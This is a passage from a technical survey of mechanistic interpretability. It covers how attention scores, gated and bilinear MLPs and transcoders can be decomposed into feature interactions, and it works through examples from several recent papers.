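This leaves the question of how the model marked 1945 as correct. The graph shows contributions from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from features on the question itself. The researchers couldn't trace the mechanism further because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

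### Is a banana yellow?

When told to reply yes or no, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". In the graphs for both prompts, features on "banana" feed into the features that lead to the answer, but those inputs don't explain why the answers differ.

The difference is in the heads that carry the edges. What Kamath and colleagues call *concordance heads* carry them in the yellow case, and *discordance heads* carry them in the red case. Both kinds compare the color on the query side with "banana" on the key side:

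| Feature pair | Score in concordance heads | Score in discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| yellow and banana | raised | lowered |
| red and banana | lowered | raised |

Each kind of head then writes a different signal into the residual stream, one for plausible properties and one for discordant statements. The researchers had expected the model to determine the banana's color first and then compare it with the stated color, but they found no clear evidence of that.

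The researchers tested the account on the yellow prompt by strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature in the query-side input to these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and even moderate changes switched the answer to "No". Scaling the output of one such head also reversed the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger changes than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that a statement must pass several checks to count as correct, while one failure is enough to reject it.

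The same heads seem to check sums. With "18+5=23?", a query-side feature for numbers that are 5 apart interacts with the 5, and the sign of this interaction again differs between the two kinds of head. But Kamath and colleagues didn't establish which other properties the heads can check or exactly what information they copy.

All of these cases come from one model and from prompts the researchers chose. The researchers label each head by what it does on one prompt, and they don't expect it to do only that on other prompts.

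### The same heads on other text

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied heads across many texts, using a tool that shows a head's strongest attention patterns and computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens. They returned to the head that selects multiple-choice answers and found that the texts on which it was most active included sentiment labels and dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. In the examples they examined, key-side features marked some content as relevant, and query-side features indicated that the model was about to repeat such content.

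These examples involve different features, so the head might do several unrelated jobs. To check, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up nearby. The closest ones also marked relevant content, although they were almost unrelated to "correct answer" in the residual stream. Their best guess is that the head has one general function, but they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

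Another head attends between line breaks, between the parts of a long word, and between the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". When the tokens form a year, the QK attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the other three digits. The researchers tried every year from 1000 to 1999 and found that the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The attributions for single years had not revealed this limit and seemed to cover the whole range.

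QK attribution also helped explain a third head, whose attention pattern made little sense from the tokens alone. The head often attends from a place to something that doesn't belong with it. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, one of which is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

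In ordinary text, though, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a". The top feature pair was "Ivory Coast" on the query side and "Zambian" on the key side. An earlier head had copied the Zambian feature to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other African countries, the median attention was 0.27. So a mismatch between countries raises the attention, but this single pair doesn't explain why most countries produced far less of it than Ivory Coast.

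Luger and colleagues examined one query token and one key token at a time. They point out that a head could attend to A when A is present and to B otherwise, by giving A the higher score, and that their method would not reveal this.

### When scores depend on distance

Most recent language models use rotary position embeddings, which make a feature pair's contribution depend on how far apart the two tokens are. Before taking the dot product, the head rotates each query and key vector by an angle that grows with its position. Suppose a query feature and a key feature both project to (1, 0), and the rotation is 60° per token. At the same token, the pair's dot product is 1. One token apart, it is cos 60° = 0.5, and three tokens apart, it is cos 180° = −1. The same pair can therefore raise the attention score at one distance and lower it at another. Real query and key vectors have many pairs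 of coordinates, each rotating at its own speed.

For a given pair of positions, the rotation angles are known and the attention score is still bilinear, so QK attribution works. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* shows how to keep one fixed matrix for each head by moving the rotations into the token vectors. The same method can also absorb bias terms in the query and key projections. It requires W_Q and W_K to have numerically stable approximate inverses, which they did in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Using a fixed matrix simplifies the computation, but each feature then has a different vector at each position, so a pair of features still has no single weight that applies to all texts.

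### Recomputing the attention weights

QK attribution divides up a score but doesn't predict how the attention pattern would change if a feature were removed. The correction for saturated attention by Kramár and colleagues, mentioned earlier, does predict it, by recomputing the attention weights. For a change to one query vector, their estimate is

effect = Σₖ (new weightₖ − old weightₖ) × gₖ

where gₖ is the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weight on position k.

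Suppose a head gives 99% of its attention to a position that supplies a value of 4, and 1% to a position that supplies 0. A change to the query lowers the first position's score by 6 and leaves the second's alone. The first position's weight falls to about 0.20:

| Method | Change in the head's output |
|---|---|
| Slope of the softmax | −0.24 |
| Weights recomputed | −3.17 |
| True change | −3.17 |

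The slope is almost zero at a weight of 0.99, so an estimate based on it leaves out nearly the whole effect. The recomputed estimate is exact here because the head's output is linear in its attention weights. It would also be exact for the feature r in the earlier example with frozen attention. Ablating r lowers the first position's weight from 0.75 to 0.5, which changes the output by (0.5 − 0.75) × 4 = −1, whereas the frozen graph had an edge of zero.

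The method handles queries by combining all the new ones with the old keys, which takes about as much compute as the model's ordinary attention step. Keys are harder, because one changed key affects the attention of every later token. Handling each key separately would take on the order of T³ operations for T tokens. But changing one key changes only one score in each softmax, which scales all the other weights by the same factor. An efficient version uses this kind of structure to reduce the number of operations to about T². The whole correction takes less compute than two forward passes.

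One test on Pythia-12B used a prompt about Barcelona and Spain and another about Beijing and China. Many of the components that the plain slope missed were queries and keys whose replacement changed an attention weight a lot. Recomputing the weights recovered most of the missed components. The formula also applies directly to removing one SAE feature from a query, which is a smaller change of the same kind, but the tests covered whole query and key vectors and don't show how accurate it would be for single features. The method still relies on a slope for everything after the attention weights.

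### Dictionaries made for attention

SAEs on the residual stream aren't trained with attention in mind. The multitoken transcoders of Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, are. An encoder computes feature activations at every token, each feature moves its activations along its own attention pattern, and a decoder turns the results into the layer's output. The pattern for feature i is a mixture of the patterns of the original heads:

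Aᵢ = Σₕ wᵢₕ Aₕ

The weights wᵢₕ are learned during training. Jermyn and colleagues call them a head loading vector, but unlike the head loadings above, they are the same for every text.

The researchers trained such transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear patterns, including one that attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s. When the researchers restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error, and the features looked less interpretable. They took this as moderate evidence that the model spreads some attention behaviors over several heads. Luger and colleagues suspect the same but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

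Multitoken transcoders take the attention patterns Aₕ from the original model, so they show what information moves and where, but not why. To explain why, Jermyn and colleagues tried a method they call *QK diagonalization*. It learns one set of features for queries and another for keys, and lets each query feature interact only with the key feature with the same index. The attention score can then be broken down into a single list of matched pairs instead of a table with thousands of entries.

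In its simplest form, the method couldn't match the original attention patterns closely with a reasonable number of active features. In almost every version, around a thousand features for induction, which is the copying of whatever followed an earlier match, contributed nearly everything, however many other features there were. Some of the induction features were specific and readable, such as one for surnames. The researchers suspect that single matched directions can't describe attention patterns well enough, and they present all of these results as preliminary.

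Another option is to start with the full table of feature pairs and remove most of its entries through training. Kamath and colleagues cite earlier work that trained SAEs with a learnable mask on the feature pairs and a penalty on the mask's size. The mask resembles the one on feature connections in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, but it applies to the products that form an attention score.

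*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the attention layer with a sparse set of new heads, which learn their own attention patterns. According to Luger and colleagues, groups of features share these patterns, and the part of each new head that computes them is as complex as the same part of an ordinary head. Each feature also writes in only one direction, as in multitoken transcoders, so a behavior that copies many kinds of content, such as induction, splits into many features.

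### Finding query and key directions by contrast

If a researcher already has a feature in mind, no dictionary is necessary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare keys that match the query in one respect with keys that don't. They average the products of query and key entries over each group and subtract:

ΔC = average of qkᵀ for matching keys − average of qkᵀ for other keys

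For example, suppose a query is (2, 1), a matching key is (3, 1) and a non-matching key is (1, 1). The outer product of the query with the matching key has rows (6, 2) and (3, 1), and with the non-matching key it has rows (2, 2) and (1, 1). The difference has rows (4, 0) and (2, 0), so only the first coordinate of the key matters for the match. With real data, a singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the query and key directions involved, and the number of large singular values shows how many dimensions the feature takes up.

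Lee and colleagues first trained single attention heads on a task with two hidden variables they had chosen. The method recovered the right number of dimensions when the head had enough dimensions to represent both variables. When it had too few, the head represented the variables in overlapping directions, and the method no longer separated them correctly.

They then applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. One test used attention heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, took up one dimension. Swapping the parts of two items' keys that lay in this five-dimensional space moved much more attention from one item to the other than the same swap in a random five-dimensional space. The swap didn't move all of the attention, so the heads must use other information as well.

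In the second test, prompts listed nine objects and their boxes, and the model had to find the box for one object. Heads can use the object's place in the list or its identity. Place took up two or three dimensions, and identity took up nine or ten. Exchanging either part alone moved some of the attention, and exchanging both moved most of it.

The method can also divide each score into a part due to place, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. QK attribution has an error term too, but this remainder can contain any feature the researcher didn't look for. If the spaces for place and identity overlap, the shared part counts toward whichever space the researcher removes first.

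### Following queries, keys and values through the model

Explaining one attention score usually raises the question of where its query and key features came from. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) trace this back through the entire model. They work with whole attention heads and MLP layers and use no dictionary.

The method treats attention and MLP layers as lookups. An attention head weights the values at earlier positions by how well their keys match the query. In an MLP, each neuron's input weights act as a key, its activation as the attention weight, and its output weights as the value. Starting from the output, the method passes credit backward to the components that wrote each input. At an attention head, one third of the credit goes to the query, one third to the key and one third to the value. The equal split is a convention, but it gives credit to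 the components that shaped the attention pattern, which a frozen attribution graph doesn't.

To measure how much a component affects a later head's pattern, Chen and colleagues compute its contribution to the score at each position and take the standard deviation. A contribution that is the same at every position correctly counts as zero, because it doesn't change the softmax's output. They checked these measures, and a similar one for MLPs, on five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They removed each tested component's output from the input of all later attention layers, or of all later MLPs, and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the measure and the drop in prediction quality was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

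Chen and colleagues also compared the traced routes with a circuit that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 Small by patching, for the John and Mary task. In that circuit, some heads suppress the repeated name by changing the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. Across 100 prompts, the suppressing heads appeared among the query inputs every time, with a median rank of 1, and among the key inputs 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10. Two other known connections, one through values and one through keys, appeared in at least 95% of cases.

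These rankings leave out the first-layer heads, which are assigned large contributions on every prompt. On control prompts without a repeated name, most of the circuit's known heads appeared much less often among the inputs, while the first-layer components hardly changed. Chen and colleagues conclude that those components act like a constant bias, and that a large contribution doesn't mean the model needs the component for the task. Their method for distinguishing such components from those the task needs requires matching prompts that don't involve the task. They could not construct such prompts for a second circuit, which GPT-2 uses to compare numbers.

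## How can two features act jointly through an MLP or a gate?

An attention score breaks down into pairs of features, so it shows directly which of them act together. Most MLPs offer no such breakdown, and their Jacobian can't supply one. Compare two possible formulas for a downstream score:

c = a·b  and  c = a + b − 1

At a = b = 1, the product and the sum both give a score of 1, and both scores rise at a rate of 1 with either feature, so their Jacobians are identical. But the product is zero if either feature is zero, whereas each feature adds the same amount to the sum regardless of the other's value.

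### Finite interactions and mixed second derivatives

The four-run calculation from the opening section, called the *finite interaction*, tells the two formulas apart:

c(both) − c(only a) − c(only b) + c(neither)

It equals 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the product and 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0 for the sum. It is also the effect of a when b is present minus the effect of a when b is absent.

The *mixed second derivative*, ∂²c/∂a∂b, makes the same comparison for very small changes. It is the rate at which the slope of c with respect to a changes as b increases. For the product c = ab, that slope is b, so the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere. Multiplying it by the two activations gives a predicted interaction of 1, which matches the interaction measured with finite changes.

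For the earlier function c = 2·ReLU(a + b − 1), the finite interaction at a = b = 1 is 2, but the mixed second derivative there is 0. The function is piecewise linear, so its slope changes only at the bend, where a + b = 1.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, derive the exact relation between the two measures for connections between attention heads and MLP layers. The same calculus applies to features:

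finite interaction = ∫∫ (∂²c/∂a∂b) da db

The integral covers every combination of activations between zero and the observed values. If the second derivative hardly varies over that range, its value at one point is enough to estimate the integral. For a smooth function, the error in this estimate shrinks with the cube of the size of the activation changes. Tan and colleagues point out that their proof doesn't cover the points where ReLU bends, although the four-run definition still works there.

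In a standard MLP, the mixed second derivative for upstream features i and m is

Σₙ (eⱼV)ₙ × φ″(hₙ) × (U dᵢ)ₙ × (U dₘ)ₙ

Two features therefore interact through a neuron only if both shift its input, its slope is changing at that input, and its output affects feature j. A calculation at a single point can misestimate the interaction, as in the earlier example with two neurons, where φ(h) = h²/2 for positive h and zero otherwise. For the second downstream feature, the second-derivative formula gives 1, so with activations of 2 and 1 the predicted interaction is 2. Four runs of the layer give 3.5 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 1.5. The prediction is too high because the second neuron's input is the first activation minus the second, so the neuron is off, with φ″ = 0, in a quarter of the range.

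In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) replace ReLU, which has a bend, with SoftPlus, a smooth curve with adjustable sharpness. Smoothing alone isn't always enough. With the sharpness at 10, the mixed second derivative of the ReLU example is only about 0.0009 at a = b = 1, while its integral over the whole range is 1.72.

Integrated Hessians averages second derivatives along the straight line from a baseline to the input. It applies integrated gradients twice, so its results are shares that sum to the total change in the output. However, a feature can receive a share even if it has no effect by itself. For c = a·b at a = b = 1, the method assigns half of the output to the pair and a quarter to each feature.

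### AND, OR and XOR

The finite interaction can be positive or negative. The table shows four simple functions of two features that are either 0 or 1:

| Function | Both, only a, only b, neither | Change when a is removed from both | Change when a is added to neither | Finite interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 2, 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
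| XOR | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Ablating one feature at a time can't distinguish AND from a sum, and it misses OR completely. Adding one feature at a time to a run where both are absent misses AND instead. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) similarly proves that methods that search for circuits can't recover a complete OR gate by corrupting parts of a normal run, or a complete AND gate by restoring parts of a corrupted run.

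In a post on attributing behavior to interactions, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris use XOR to illustrate how one input can reverse the effect of another. A smooth formula for XOR is c = a + b − 2ab, whose slope with respect to a is 1 when b = 0 and −1 when b = 1. If both values of b are equally common, the average slope is zero, so a Jacobian averaged over many texts would show no connection from a to c.

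Their example from a real model is the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small. Some attention heads copy the right name to the output, and backup heads do so mainly when the main heads don't. Suppose the main heads contribute 3, and the backup heads contribute 2 if the main heads are missing and nothing otherwise. Ablating the backup heads leaves the output at 3, ablating the main heads lowers it to 2, and ablating both lowers it to 0, so the finite interaction is 3 − 3 − 2 + 0 = −2. These numbers are made up because the researchers who found the backup heads showed that an interaction existed but, according to MacLeod and colleagues, didn't measure it explicitly.

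The size of an interaction also depends on what replaces a removed feature. MacLeod and colleagues draw replacement inputs from other examples, instead of using zero, and average the results. If a and b vary independently, the interaction in c = a·b is then (a − average a) × (b − average b). With both averages at 0.5, the interaction at a = b = 1 is 0.25, compared with 1 for ablation to zero. The choice should matter little for most dictionary features, since a feature that is active at 1% of tokens nearly always gets a replacement value of zero.

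### How a gate lets one feature control another

A neuron in a standard MLP combines features only by adding them up and passing the sum through a curve. If the neuron is strongly active, the curve is nearly straight and the features hardly interact. A gated neuron multiplies two projections of its input, σ(g) × h, and a product still produces an interaction where the curve is straight. Its mixed second derivative is

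σ′(g) × (gᵢhₘ + hᵢgₘ) + σ″(g) × h × gᵢgₘ

where gᵢ and hᵢ are the amounts that one unit of feature i adds to g and h. For a strongly active gate, σ′ is close to 1 and σ″ is close to 0, so the product terms remain.

Suppose feature a raises g from −4 to 4, feature b raises h from 0 to 2, and σ is SiLU:

| Active features | σ(g) | h | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.93 | 2 | 7.86 |
| Only a | 3.93 | 0 | 0 |
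| Only b | −0.07 | 2 | −0.14 |
| Neither | −0.07 | 0 | 0 |

Feature a has no effect by itself, but it determines how much b matters. The edge from b is 7.86 when a is active and −0.14 when it isn't. The mixed second derivative at the original activations gives an estimate of 16.8 for the interaction, about twice the finite interaction of 8, because the gate is closed for roughly half of a's range.

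### Finding gating by comparing Jacobians

A gate changes the slope of another feature's effect, so we can look for gating by comparing the Jacobian on different inputs. An entry that is large on some texts and near zero on others suggests that something is switching the connection on and off. But natural texts differ in many features, so this comparison alone doesn't identify the feature responsible.

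A more direct test is to ablate feature i and compute the Jacobian again with all the other upstream features held fixed. Its interaction with feature m is then approximately

uₘ × (Wⱼₘ with i − Wⱼₘ without i)

For the gated neuron above, this method gives exactly 8, because the output is linear in b. It also works when the function has many bends. For c = 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) at a = b = 0.9, the slope for b is 2 with a present and 0 without it, so the estimate is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The true interaction is 1.6, while using the second derivative at that point gives an estimate of 0. Nobody appears to have tested this use of the Jacobian on dictionary features.

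In an attribution graph with transcoders and frozen attention, the encoder score is a sum of edges, so two features that feed directly into it don't interact in the score. They can still interact in the activation, through the threshold. In the earlier example with edges of 2, 1.5 and −0.5 and a threshold of 2, the activation is 3 with all three features and 0 if either or both of the positive ones are missing. The interaction between the two positive features in the activation is therefore 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3.

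### Bilinear MLPs

The curve σ is what prevents us from reading a gated layer's interactions directly from its weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study layers without it:

MLP(x) = V (Gx ⊙ Ux)

They found that transformers with these layers performed as well as the usual gated kind when trained for the same time, and slightly worse when trained on the same amount of data.

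With an SAE on each side, and leaving out reconstruction errors and biases, the score of a downstream feature j is a sum over pairs of upstream features:

score of j = Σᵢ Σₘ uᵢ uₘ Bᵢₘ

Bᵢₘ = ½ Σₙ (eⱼV)ₙ × [(G dᵢ)ₙ (U dₘ)ₙ + (U dᵢ)ₙ (G dₘ)ₙ]

Each downstream feature has its own table B, which depends only on the weights, not on the text. The finite interaction between features i and m is 2uᵢuₘBᵢₘ, because the pair appears twice in the sum, and the mixed second derivative gives exactly the same value. The Jacobian is also exact. Its entry for feature m is 2Σᵢ uᵢBᵢₘ, so we can trace any change in that entry between two inputs to particular features.

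Pearce and colleagues simplify these tables with an eigendecomposition, which rewrites the score as a sum of squares:

score = Σᵣ λᵣ (vᵣ · x)²

The vectors vᵣ are perpendicular directions in the layer's input, and the numbers λᵣ are their weights. For example, the product a·b equals ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)². The two terms cancel when only one feature is present, but when both features equal 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. An AND-like interaction therefore appears as two directions, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight of about the same size.

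This pattern appears in a six-layer bilinear model trained on simple children's stories. One output feature is active on negations such as "not" and "never", and promotes positive words such as "good". Its largest interactions are between input features for negation and input features that promote negative words. Neither group has much effect without the other, so the layer switches the prediction from a negative word to a positive one only after a negation. The decomposition has two large weights, 0.62 and −0.66. An estimate from the two corresponding directions correlated at 0.66 with the feature's activation, and at 0.76 on texts where the feature was active.

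The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit, but a broader test suggests that one or two directions are often enough to describe an output feature. Across output features in three bilinear language models, approximations using a single direction had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation. With two directions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. These figures cover only inputs where the feature was active. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the approximated activation is the right size, and the directions can mix several concepts.

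Pearce and colleagues also tried the method on a small image classifier whose rule other researchers had chosen in advance. The classifier had to answer "true" if a handwritten digit resembled either a particular image of a 1 or its negative. The decomposition produced one dominant direction, which matched the target image. Squaring makes that direction respond equally to the image and its negative, so it implements the whole rule. They had to train a bilinear version of the classifier because their method doesn't work on the original architecture.

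### How many pairs there are to check

32 active upstream features form 496 pairs. Measuring the finite interaction of every pair takes 529 runs of the layer per token: one with nothing removed, 32 single ablations and 496 double ablations. Each run covers every downstream feature, so this is practical for a few tokens. Recomputing the Jacobian after each single ablation takes only 33 Jacobians, including the one with nothing removed. Groups of three are harder because there are 4,960 of them.

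A search over active features can't find the joint effect an active feature would have with an inactive one. Covering a whole dictionary would mean checking hundreds of millions of pairs, each of which could affect any downstream feature.

MacLeod and colleagues suggest a quick check for interactions within a group of components, which is to ablate the whole group and compare the change with the sum of the changes from ablating each one alone. For 32 features this takes 34 runs. A difference shows that some of them interact but not which ones, and positive and negative interactions could cancel.

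*H-Sets* (2026), a method for image classifiers, builds groups of interacting inputs. It starts from the input with the largest integrated-gradients score, uses second derivatives to find the inputs that interact with it most, and repeats the search from those. This avoids testing every pair, but the search might never start from either of two features combined by XOR. When both are active, integrated gradients give each a score of zero, as Janizek and colleagues show.

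### What measurements on language models show

Few studies have measured how dictionary features in language models act jointly. Apart from the work on bilinear models, none appears to report finite interactions or mixed second derivatives for pairs of SAE or transcoder features acting on individual downstream features.

Li's double ablations come close to measuring how two features act jointly, but the prediction errors he reports combine the interaction between the features with each feature's own curvature. A small error in a score can also change which features TopK selects.

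Ma and colleagues' random removals provide the most extensive data. To test whether the small interactions they saw were specific to SAE features, they mixed the 16 features' contributions into 16 new directions with the same total. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, an additive model left 2.2% of the variation unexplained with the SAE features and 12.0% with the mixed directions. The unexplained share was lower for the SAE features in all 18 combinations of model and behavior. SAE training therefore seems to find directions that interact relatively little, even though it contains no term for interactions.

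Halving features instead of removing them made the additive model more accurate in eight of nine settings. We would expect this from a smooth function, because an interaction grows with the product of the two changes. Interactions were also usually smaller when the researchers intervened at later layers. The mixed directions showed the same trend, so part of the reason must be that fewer layers remain after the intervention.

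Pairs seem to account for much of what single effects miss. With 16 features, an additive model, which has only single effects, has 17 coefficients, and a pairwise model adds 120 pair terms for a total of 137. When Ma and colleagues replaced the pair terms with 120 randomly chosen three-way terms, the model ranked unseen subsets less accurately in all 18 combinations. In the steering test on MMLU-Pro, however, the pairwise model still left 39% of the variation unexplained, compared with 64% for the additive model.

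A pair effect averaged over many subsets of the other features can differ from the result of a double ablation on the original prompt. Suppose c = a·b·d and all three features are 1. A double ablation gives an interaction of 1 between a and b. The interaction is 0 when d is removed, so averaging equally over the cases with and without d gives 0.5.

Other work studies interactions between words, or between features in one dictionary. Janizek and colleagues applied Integrated Hessians to a small transformer that classifies movie reviews, and found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in "this movie was not bad". *PolySAE* (2026) adds products of features to an SAE's decoder. One learned product combines "coffee" and "star" in contexts about Starbucks. These products describe how features combine within one activation vector, but don't show how a later layer responds to them.

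### Sparsely gated linear neurons

One can also design a layer so that its gating is explicit. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaces the MLP with a large pool of linear neurons and a separate network that selects a few of them for each token:

output = Σₙ gₙ × outₙ × (inₙ · x)

Here inₙ and outₙ are neuron n's input and output vectors, and gₙ is its gating weight. The gating network scores all the neurons and sets every gₙ to zero except the eight largest. (The actual layer adds up several such sums.) Once the gating weights are fixed, the layer is exactly linear, and its feature-to-feature Jacobian is

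Wⱼᵢ = Σₙ gₙ × (eⱼ · outₙ) × (inₙ · dᵢ)

This Jacobian omits features' effects on the gating weights, just as a graph with frozen attention omits their effects on the attention weights. Suppose feature a gives a neuron a gating weight of 2, and feature b supplies an input of 3. The neuron's output is 6, the edge from b is 6 and the edge from a is 0, even though ablating a would lower the gating weight to zero and remove the whole output. The design's advantage is that the gating weights are visible, so one can separately study what sets them and what the neurons compute.

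Schug trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and compared them with standard, gated and mixture-of-experts models that used the same training compute. In the summary he reports better text prediction across compute budgets, but in the main text he calls the results "competitive". Linear neurons seem to help. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 18.2 with linear neurons and 20.6 to 21.1 with three common activation functions. Models that use the same compute can still take different amounts of time to train, because current hardware favors dense layers.

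The interpretability tests used a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Tokens with similar gating weights often had related roles. For example, names clustered near pronouns, and the gating weights for "dog" resembled those for other animals. Other tokens, such as "wore", had no close or meaningful neighbors.

To test whether the gating weights affect the model's predictions, Schug used prompts such as "The turtle was", which the stories often continue with "slow". He ran the model on a prompt with one noun but used the gating weights from a prompt with a different noun. This moved the prediction only moderately toward the other noun's adjective. The effect was stronger when he replaced the weights at the noun than at the last word, and much stronger when he replaced them in all four layers than in any single layer. Because the experiment changes only the gating, it is direct evidence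 that gates carry some of the information about the noun, but it doesn't identify which upstream features set the gates.

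## Does a replacement model respond to changes as the original does?

Researchers have to build gates like Schug's into a model before training it. To study an existing model, most researchers replace its MLPs with transcoders. The edges they measure then describe the original model only if the transcoders respond to changes as the MLPs do. Ameisen and colleagues use *mechanistic faithfulness* to mean how closely these responses match.

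Training a replacement model to match the original's outputs doesn't guarantee that it responds to changes in the same way. Suppose a layer computes f(x) = x, and x is always 0 or 1 in the training data. The replacement g(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) has no training error, but its slope is 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, while the original's slope is 1 at both points. Lowering x from 1 to 0.5 halves the original's output but reduces the replacement's output to 0.

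Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, writes that he and others underappreciated this risk when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. Jacobian SAEs avoid the problem because they keep the original MLP. Transcoders have some protection because they have to reproduce the true output of every layer after a single nonlinear step. Olah compares this to sorting. Many sorting algorithms exist, but two that must have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm.

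### A transcoder that memorizes

Olah's example shows that the protection can fail even for one layer. The original layer takes the absolute value of each coordinate, which two ReLU neurons per coordinate compute exactly:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly these neurons as its features. (Olah used a sparsity penalty that levels off for large activations. With the usual penalty on their sum, the transcoder learned duplicate features.)

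He then made one input appear again and again, the point p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed a feature for it:

y += p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

This *datapoint feature* recognizes p and outputs p. The original layer has no such feature. The sparsity penalty favors it because it handles p with one active feature, while the correct solution needs three. The features for the three separate coordinates also changed so that they stayed off at p. Memorization depended on the product of p's frequency in the data and the strength of the penalty. In one of Olah's examples, p made up only 5% of the data.

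A version with made-up weights shows what this does to the derivatives. Let the datapoint feature be ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and let the feature for x₁ be ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), with similar ones for x₂ and x₃. (These weights give wrong answers for some ordinary inputs, for instance when x₂ alone is negative. A real transcoder also accepts some error in exchange for sparsity.)

| First three inputs | Original output | Transcoder output |
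|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The transcoder's output matches the original's exactly at p, but its Jacobian is different. Each of the three outputs in the original depends on one input, and the Jacobian for these coordinates has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the transcoder, every output depends on all three inputs, and all nine entries are 1. Someone tracing edges through the transcoder at p would find six connections that don't exist in the original.

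### Matching the derivatives

Since the two Jacobians differ so clearly, Olah suggests adding the difference to the training loss. *Jacobian matching* penalizes

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries. Computing both matrices for every token would take far too much compute, so he multiplies them by a random vector v instead:

K × ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

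K is a constant that depends on the distribution v is drawn from. Averaged over many random vectors, this equals the full penalty, and each product takes little compute.

In the example, the Jacobians differ by 1 in six places, so the full penalty is 6. Suppose each entry of v is +1 or −1 at random, so K is 1. The estimate is 12 if all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise. The average is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6.

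In Olah's toy problem, the extra penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the three coordinates were still slightly off. He presents the result as very preliminary, like thoughts shared at a lab meeting.

A transcoder could also match the original model's derivative artificially, using features that add almost nothing to the output or the sparsity penalty. For example, ReLU(100x − 99.9) has an activation of only 0.1 at x = 1 but a slope of 100. Olah's leveling penalty discourages this because it penalizes weak activations more heavily, and he suggests that one could also penalize each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

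A perfect match to the original model's Jacobian may not be desirable. If a model spreads one feature over 10 neurons that also serve other features, activating that feature makes the layer slightly sensitive to the others. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the active feature and nine small ones, caused by superposition, that a readable replacement should leave out.

Matching Jacobians also can't show which features are the right ones, because models with different features can have the same Jacobian. For example, the absolute value of x equals both ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and 2·ReLU(x) − x. The two formulas have the same slope everywhere except at x = 0, where the slope is undefined. The first has one feature for positive numbers and another for negative numbers, while the second has a single feature plus a fixed linear term.

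### Few active features make a low-rank map

Even a perfectly trained transcoder may be unable to match an MLP's Jacobian. Each active feature responds only to changes along its encoder row and writes only along its decoder direction. With 32 active features, the transcoder's Jacobian therefore has rank at most 32, so its output can change in at most 32 independent directions. In Pythia-160M, where the input and output vectors have 768 entries, input changes along at least 736 independent directions don't affect the transcoder's output, as long as they are small enough to leave the same features active.

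Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) point out in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* that a real MLP's local map has a relatively high rank. How much this matters depends on the strength of the directions that a low-rank approximation leaves out. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it responds in each of its independent directions. Cosine similarity compares two matrices by treating each as one long list of numbers, and is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. If all 768 singular values of the true Jacobian were equal, the best rank-32 approximation would have a cosine similarity of only 0.20 with it. If 32 of the values were 1 and the rest 0.1, the best rank-32 approximation would reach 0.90.

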